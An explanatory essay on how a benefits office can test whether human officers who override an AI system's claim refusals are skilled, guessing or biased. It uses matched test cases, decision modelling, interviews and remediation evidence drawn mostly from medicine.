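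Some disagreement is normal. If two officers are each right about 90% of files and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 18% of them (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If one of them is right only 70% of the time, that rises to 34%.

Research on prescribing software suggests that reviewers who give stock reasons for their decisions are not necessarily careless. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined warnings at two Saudi hospitals, where doctors overrode 4.2 million of 4.4 million. The recorded reason was "Physician Approved Override" for 43% of the overrides and "No Overridden Reason Selected" for 38%. Doctors typed their own entry in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as "CCCC". When two pharmacists checked 307 overrides against the patients' records,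 they judged 79.5% of them appropriate. That figure doesn't represent all 4.2 million overrides, because the pharmacists checked similar numbers of most types of warning, however common each type was. For warnings about newly recorded allergies, they judged only 43% of the overrides appropriate.

A sensible reason can be just as misleading. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) compared American prescribers' stated reasons for overriding drug warnings with what they did next. In 121 appropriate overrides, the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient as recommended, but the study found the monitoring in only 43. In another 80 overrides, the prescriber had chosen "other" and explained nothing, but the patient's notes contained a possible reason for 70 of them. Those may not be the reasons the prescribers had in mind, but a missing explanation was clearly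 poor evidence that the prescriber had no reason.

An office that watches several signals will get false alarms. If each of five independent signals has a 5% chance of flagging a good officer, about 23% of good officers will set off at least one (1 − 0.95⁵). A flag is a reason to look at an officer's files, but it shouldn't be enough for a sanction.

### "Did not look right"

Suppose the stock-phrase signal flags Officer 4. An auditor checks 20 of her overrides and finds that the system was wrong in 18, but her note on every file is "did not look right".

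If only 5% of recommended refusals are wrong, someone who overrode at random would be right about one time in 20, so 18 correct overrides out of 20 practically rules out guessing. But if her manager sends her the files that claimants have complained about, and nine in ten of those refusals are wrong, she could get 18 out of 20 by guessing.

The audit also says nothing about the errors she missed. Suppose these 20 were her only overrides in 1,000 files, 50 of which had wrong recommendations. Her catch rate is then 36% and her false override rate 2 in 950, or about 0.2%:

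d′ = z(0.36) − z(0.002) ≈ −0.36 + 2.86 = 2.50

That is higher than Reviewer B's 2.12, so Officer 4 is better than B at telling files apart. But because she acts only when she is very sure, 32 families go without support.

Her note could have several explanations.

| Possible cause | Example | Most useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled perception | She notices repayments without being able to name them | Matched cases |
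| Guessing | She overrides at random in a queue full of errors | Matched cases |
| Irrelevant cue | She reacts to a bank's logo | Matched cases, or a model of her past decisions |
| Unlawful cue | She trusts claimants with British surnames | The same, including refusals she validated |
| Copying | She follows a colleague, or pastes files into a chatbot | Deciding alone |
| Poor writing or lack of time | She has a good reason but doesn't write it down | An interview over the file |

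The unlawful cue is easy to miss because every override can be right. If half of the 50 wrongly refused claimants have foreign surnames, and all 18 people whose refusals she overturned have British ones, she has caught 18 of 25 errors in one group and none of 25 in the other. An auditor who looks only at her overrides will find that all 18 were correct.

### Matched cases

Matched cases are pairs of test files that differ in only one fact. The office takes a closed file and makes a copy in which, say, the £400 from the claimant's sister is a gift instead of a loan. This difference is relevant, so the decision should change. In another pair, only the claimant's surname or bank differs, so the decision should stay the same. Ten pairs of each kind make 40 files, or one day's work, but the office should spread them over several weeks so that Officer 4 doesn't recognise the second file in a pair.

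| Decisions changed: relevant difference | Decisions changed: irrelevant difference | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | She responds to what matters, which points to skill |
| 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | No sign of skill; tossing a coin for each file would give this on average |
| 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | She responds to relevant facts, but also to irrelevant ones |
| 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | She hardly responds to the files at all |

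The result in the top row is strong evidence even though the test is short. If her ten changed decisions had fallen at random among the 20 pairs, nine or more would have been on the relevant pairs only about one time in 1,800. The examiner also has to check the direction of each change, since an officer who refuses in the loan file and pays in the gift file has changed her decision but got both files wrong.

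The result is much weaker evidence that she ignores irrelevant facts, because one change in ten pairs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 39%. If the change was in a pair with different banks, it may have been a slip, and the office can check by giving her a few pairs of identical files. If it was in a pair with different surnames, the office should test surnames separately. No changes in 29 such pairs would support the claim that surnames sway her less than 10% of the time.

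Matched cases can test only the facts that someone thought to change, so a manager who has never noticed the green bank logo won't make a pair to test it.

### Taking away the recommendation

Officer 4 can't be copying the system when she overrides it, but she may be copying someone or something else. The simplest check is to have her decide a set of files without colleagues or other software. The office can also show her three versions of the same closed file, some weeks apart: one with the system's recommendation to refuse, one with the recommendation reversed and one with none. If she judges from the bank statement, her decision will be the same each time. If she is reacting to something on the recommendation screen, such as a low confidence score, her decision will probably change.

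In daily work, the office could record her first judgement, the system's output and her final decision, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026) recommends for clinicians. Changes from right to wrong then show where the system misled her. The office could also compare people who have the AI with people who don't. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which studies court rulings against defendants who never responded, measures over-reliance by counting the cases in which assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation and unassisted ones got the answer right. Assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they lost less from over-reliance than they gained from following good advice.

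Whichever method the office uses, it needs files on which the system fails. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, explain why with what they call the AI floor, c, which is the chance of success for someone who just hands in the AI's answer. If P is a candidate's own chance of success with the AI, a question provides only a fraction of the information about the candidate that it would provide with no floor:

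1 − c/P

Suppose an officer is right about 90% of a certain kind of file, and the system alone is right about 60%. The examiner then learns a third as much about her from each file as if copying the system never worked (1 − 0.60/0.90). The examiner learns nothing about her from a file the system is certain to get right. A seeded error keeps its full value because its floor, the score she would get by copying the system, is zero. Peh and colleagues also want examiners to measure the floor again whenever the model changes.

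### Modelling her past decisions

Policy capturing uses statistics to work out which facts sway a person's judgements, without asking the person. A researcher gives someone many cases in which the facts vary, records each judgement and runs a regression, whose weights show how much each fact moved the judgements. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, a study of Irish GPs and chronic back pain, these regressions explained on average 78% of the variation in a GP's severity ratings and 71% of the variation in a GP's predictions of future disability. The GPs gave more weight to current pain when they judged severity, and more to the patient's motivation when they predicted disability.

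The same method can show when reviewers rely on bad cues. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, a study protocol, proposes counting the doctors whose judgements depend on facts that don't predict the outcome. It cautions that a model can predict a doctor's judgements accurately without showing what the doctor was thinking.

For Officer 4, the most interesting part is what the model leaves out. The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, compares a person's use of the facts with how well the same facts predict the truth. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* sets out its components, which fit together as follows:

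rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Here rₐ is her accuracy, measured as the correlation between her judgements and the right answers. Rₑ is how well the listed facts predict the right answers, and Rₛ is how well they predict her judgements. G is how closely her weighting of the facts matches the correct one. C, "unmodeled knowledge", is the correlation between the parts of her judgements and the parts of the right answers that the listed facts don't explain.

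Suppose she rates 100 files from 0 to 100 for how likely the recommendation is to be wrong, and the office finds G = 0.9, Rₑ = 0.8, Rₛ = 0.6 and C = 0.5. Then

rₐ = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.43 + 0.24 = 0.67

More than a third of her accuracy comes from something that isn't on the office's list. Tacit skill should produce roughly this result, but so would relying on the green logo while it still predicted the right answer. A high C is therefore a reason for the office to keep looking for the source of her accuracy.

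Her real decisions are a poor substitute for the 100 rated files. By a common rule of thumb, a regression needs about ten overrides for each fact it includes, so her 20 overrides would support a model with two facts. Facts in real files are also correlated. If most claimants with foreign surnames use the same two banks, a regression may not separate the effect of surname from that of bank, whereas the office can vary the two independently in test files.

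### Going back over the file with her

Examiners in medicine have used chart-stimulated recall since the early 1980s, originally to recertify emergency physicians. The doctor opens the record of a patient they treated, describes what happened, and answers questions about why they did one thing and not another. *A scoping review of the potential for chart stimulated recall* (Sinnott, Kelly and Bradley, 2017) found that these interviews reveal influences on doctors' decisions that the record omits, and differences between what doctors do and what they believe they do. Two of the studies it covered argued that three to five charts are enough, citing the method's track record in competence assessment.

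The examiner could show Officer 4 one of the 18 files and ask her to point to where it stopped looking right. She might point to two £50 payments back to the person who had sent the £400. If she can do this in file after file, she had a reason but didn't write it down.

Sinnott and colleagues warn of biases in recall and in the choice of charts, so the examiner should pick the files, include some that the reviewer got wrong, and interview her soon after the decisions. People also sincerely give reasons that they have invented, so the repayments may not be her real reason. The office can test this with a few more matched pairs of files, where only one file in each pair includes the repayments. If she passes, the office has learned a cue worth teaching to everyone, as the hospital did from its neonatal nurses.

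### What to do at each stage

What the office does next should depend on the cause. If Officer 4 is skilled but writes badly, she needs help with her notes and can keep reviewing. Until her notes improve, a second reviewer could check her refusals and write the reasons for them, since a thin note does little harm when she pays a claim. If she is judging by surname, she should stop reviewing at once.

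American law has a detailed precedent for dealing with reviewers who simply lack skill. People who examine Pap smears for signs of cervical cancer must take a test every year, and the rules in the eCFR, as of August 2026, set out what happens after each failure. The right-hand column adapts these rules to the benefits office.

| Stage | Pap smears | Possible equivalent for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
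| Yearly test | Ten slides in at most two hours, with 90% to pass | A test with seeded errors |
| First failure | A new ten-slide test within 45 days of the notice | A retest on fresh files, and a colleague checks a sample of her refusals |
| Second failure | Documented training in the area of failure; someone re-examines every later slide until she scores 90% on a 20-slide test | Practice with feedback, and a second reviewer on every decision |
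| Third failure | She stops immediately; she needs at least 35 hours of formal education and 90% on a 20-slide test to return | She stops reviewing, or keeps only the case types on which she does well, until she passes a longer test |

An unexcused absence from a retest counts as a failure. The laboratory has to arrange the retests and the training. If it doesn't, the government can bar it from this kind of testing and suspend its public insurance payments for the work.

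The stages make sense statistically, because failing one ten-slide test is weak evidence of incompetence. If every slide counted equally (the real scoring penalises some mistakes more heavily), someone who classifies 90% of slides correctly in the long run would fail a ten-slide test about 26% of the time. She would fail two in a row about 7% of the time, and all three tests, including the 20-slide one, about 2% of the time. But the extra chances also help weak examiners. Someone who is right 70% of the time and learns nothing from the training would pass one of the three tests about 30% of the time. An office that copied these stages should therefore keep planting errors in the work of anyone who passed at the second or third attempt.

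These rules don't require examinees to explain anything. A person who can't say why a cell looks cancerous may keep reading slides as long as she classifies them correctly. So in at least one field where mistakes can kill, regulators accept accurate classification without an explanation.

They also don't require the laboratory to recheck the slides she read before she failed. A benefits office should recheck past work, since the claimants she let down may still be without support. The ICO's toolkit advises organisations to have a process for re-reviewing or overturning decisions, for example when there is "one rogue human reviewer". An officer who reviews 40 files a day for 220 days handles 8,800 a year, and rechecking them all at ten minutes each would take almost 1,500 hours. If her failures are concentrated among self-employed claimants, who make up a tenth of her files, the office can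 start with those files, which would take about 150 hours. If she was using an unlawful cue, it should start with the refusals she approved in the group she disfavoured.

### Does retraining work?

The best evidence comes from doctors in training who reason badly about patients, and it is encouraging but thin. Guerrasio and Aagaard (2014), in *Methods and Outcomes for the Remediation of Clinical Reasoning*, put 53 medical learners through a ten-step plan. Afterwards, 51 passed a reassessment by staff independent of the programme, and 38 went on to graduate from their original programme or practise in good standing. Teachers spent 2 to 100 hours on each learner, with a mean of 29.6.

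*A Targeted Clinical Reasoning Remediation Program for Residents and Fellows in Need* (Parsons, Dreicer and colleagues, 2024) describes a coaching program for trainee doctors that began by finding the step at which each one went wrong. The trainee thought aloud through a case while a coach frequently stopped them to ask for the reasoning behind a decision. Of the 38 trainees, 16 mainly had trouble coming up with possible diagnoses, and six with gathering information. Each trainee then practised the step they found difficult, on typical cases first and harder ones later. The coaches spent about 23 hours per trainee, more than half of it on preparation. When the researchers wrote up the results, 33 of the 38 trainees were in good standing.

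Neither study had a control group. Supervisors refer trainees when they are doing especially badly, and some of these trainees would have improved anyway. "Good standing" is also an imprecise measure of reasoning. Swatan, Ummah and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for remediating clinical reasoning skill deficits in underperforming residents*, found 20 studies on the subject, but only these two reported outcomes specifically for people with reasoning problems.

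The evidence on teaching people to justify their decisions matters more for Officer 4. In *Deliberate practice of diagnostic clinical reasoning reveals low performance*, 121 medical students worked through ten or eleven simulated cases and got detailed feedback on each. Their scores for justifying a diagnosis were 30–48% lower than their scores for other skills, including finding the correct diagnosis. So people commonly decide better than they can explain. The students made particularly little use of facts that counted against the wrong diagnoses. Their justification scores rose by 40% over the cases, but without a comparison group we can't say how much of that came from the feedback.

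Explaining can also be a way to practise. In self-explanation, learners explain each step to themselves as they work through a case. According to Chamberland, Setrakian and colleagues (2019), in *Does providing the correct diagnosis as feedback after self-explanation improve medical students*, earlier studies found that this improves students' diagnoses even without feedback, and the evidence on whether feedback adds anything is conflicting. *Teaching clinical reasoning through hypothetico-deduction is (slightly) better than self-explanation* found self-explanation slightly less effective than having small groups propose diagnoses and test them as new information arrived. For the benefits officer, that would mean listing what the £400 could be, such as wages, a gift or a loan, and then looking for the payment that would settle which it was.

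No one seems to have published a trial of retraining people who review AI decisions badly. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians practise on deliberately wrong AI recommendations, but didn't test this. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two experiments on ways of helping people judge AI output, says that giving people meaningful help is "non-trivial" when they know the AI is usually right. Improvement is also difficult to measure, because a 2026 review cited by Peh and colleagues found no validated test of an individual's full set of skills for controlling AI agents.

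An office that retrains its reviewers could therefore use the opportunity to find out whether retraining works. If several fail in the same month, it could retrain half of them immediately and the other half six weeks later, with a second reviewer checking everyone's decisions in the meantime, and test both groups before the later one starts.

### The officer who explains well but decides badly

Officer 3 can recite the rule on loans but misses most errors. He is more dangerous than Officer 4 because his notes will satisfy a manager who samples them, and he may also argue his case well when someone questions a decision.

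For the claimant, this officer's explanations don't make up for the errors he misses. If retests on fresh files confirm the problem, he should stop validating refusals alone. He needs practice in recognising a loan in a real bank statement, with immediate feedback. A coach who has him think aloud can find out whether he overlooks the repayments or sees them but fails to connect them. Meanwhile, he could write the reasons for refusals that other officers have checked, or help Officer 4 put her reasons into words.

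If an office had to choose between them, it should keep Officer 4 on the files, provided that she has passed the matched cases and her catch rate is acceptable. Her 18 correct overrides alone wouldn't justify that choice, because she catches only 36% of wrong refusals. But her fault may be easier to correct than his, because she already tells the files apart and mainly needs to act on weaker suspicions.

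### Treating staff fairly

Poor performance has many causes besides lack of ability. *Challenges, Strategies, and Explanatory Mechanisms in Clinical Skills Remediation Programs* lists doctors' health, personal circumstances and workplaces among them. An officer who writes "did not look right" may be dyslexic, working in her second language, or clearing 120 files a day. The office should rule out these causes before it sends her for retraining. It could also let her dictate her notes.

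The office should tell officers in advance that it times their work and plants errors in some files, but not which files. If it suspects an officer, it should show them the evidence and let them respond, because the auditor may have misread the file. It should test everyone for reliance on unlawful cues, since a manager who tests only the people they distrust may be acting on their own prejudice.

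Parsons and colleagues kept coaching apart from formal assessment, so the people who decided a trainee's future did not learn of mistakes the trainee made in front of the coach. Swatan and colleagues list psychological safety, meaning that people can admit mistakes without fear, among the factors that help remediation succeed. A benefits office could follow this by having one person coach Officer 3 and another mark his retest. The coach would still need to report anything that puts claimants at risk, such as an admission that he had been judging by surname, and the office should tell Officer 3 this before he starts.

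*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reviewers with speed targets should not suffer in their careers for overriding the system. The same should apply to writing an honest note. If Officer 4 gets into trouble for writing "did not look right", she can easily learn to write "income wrongly calculated" instead, and the office will no longer know which of her decisions to ask about.
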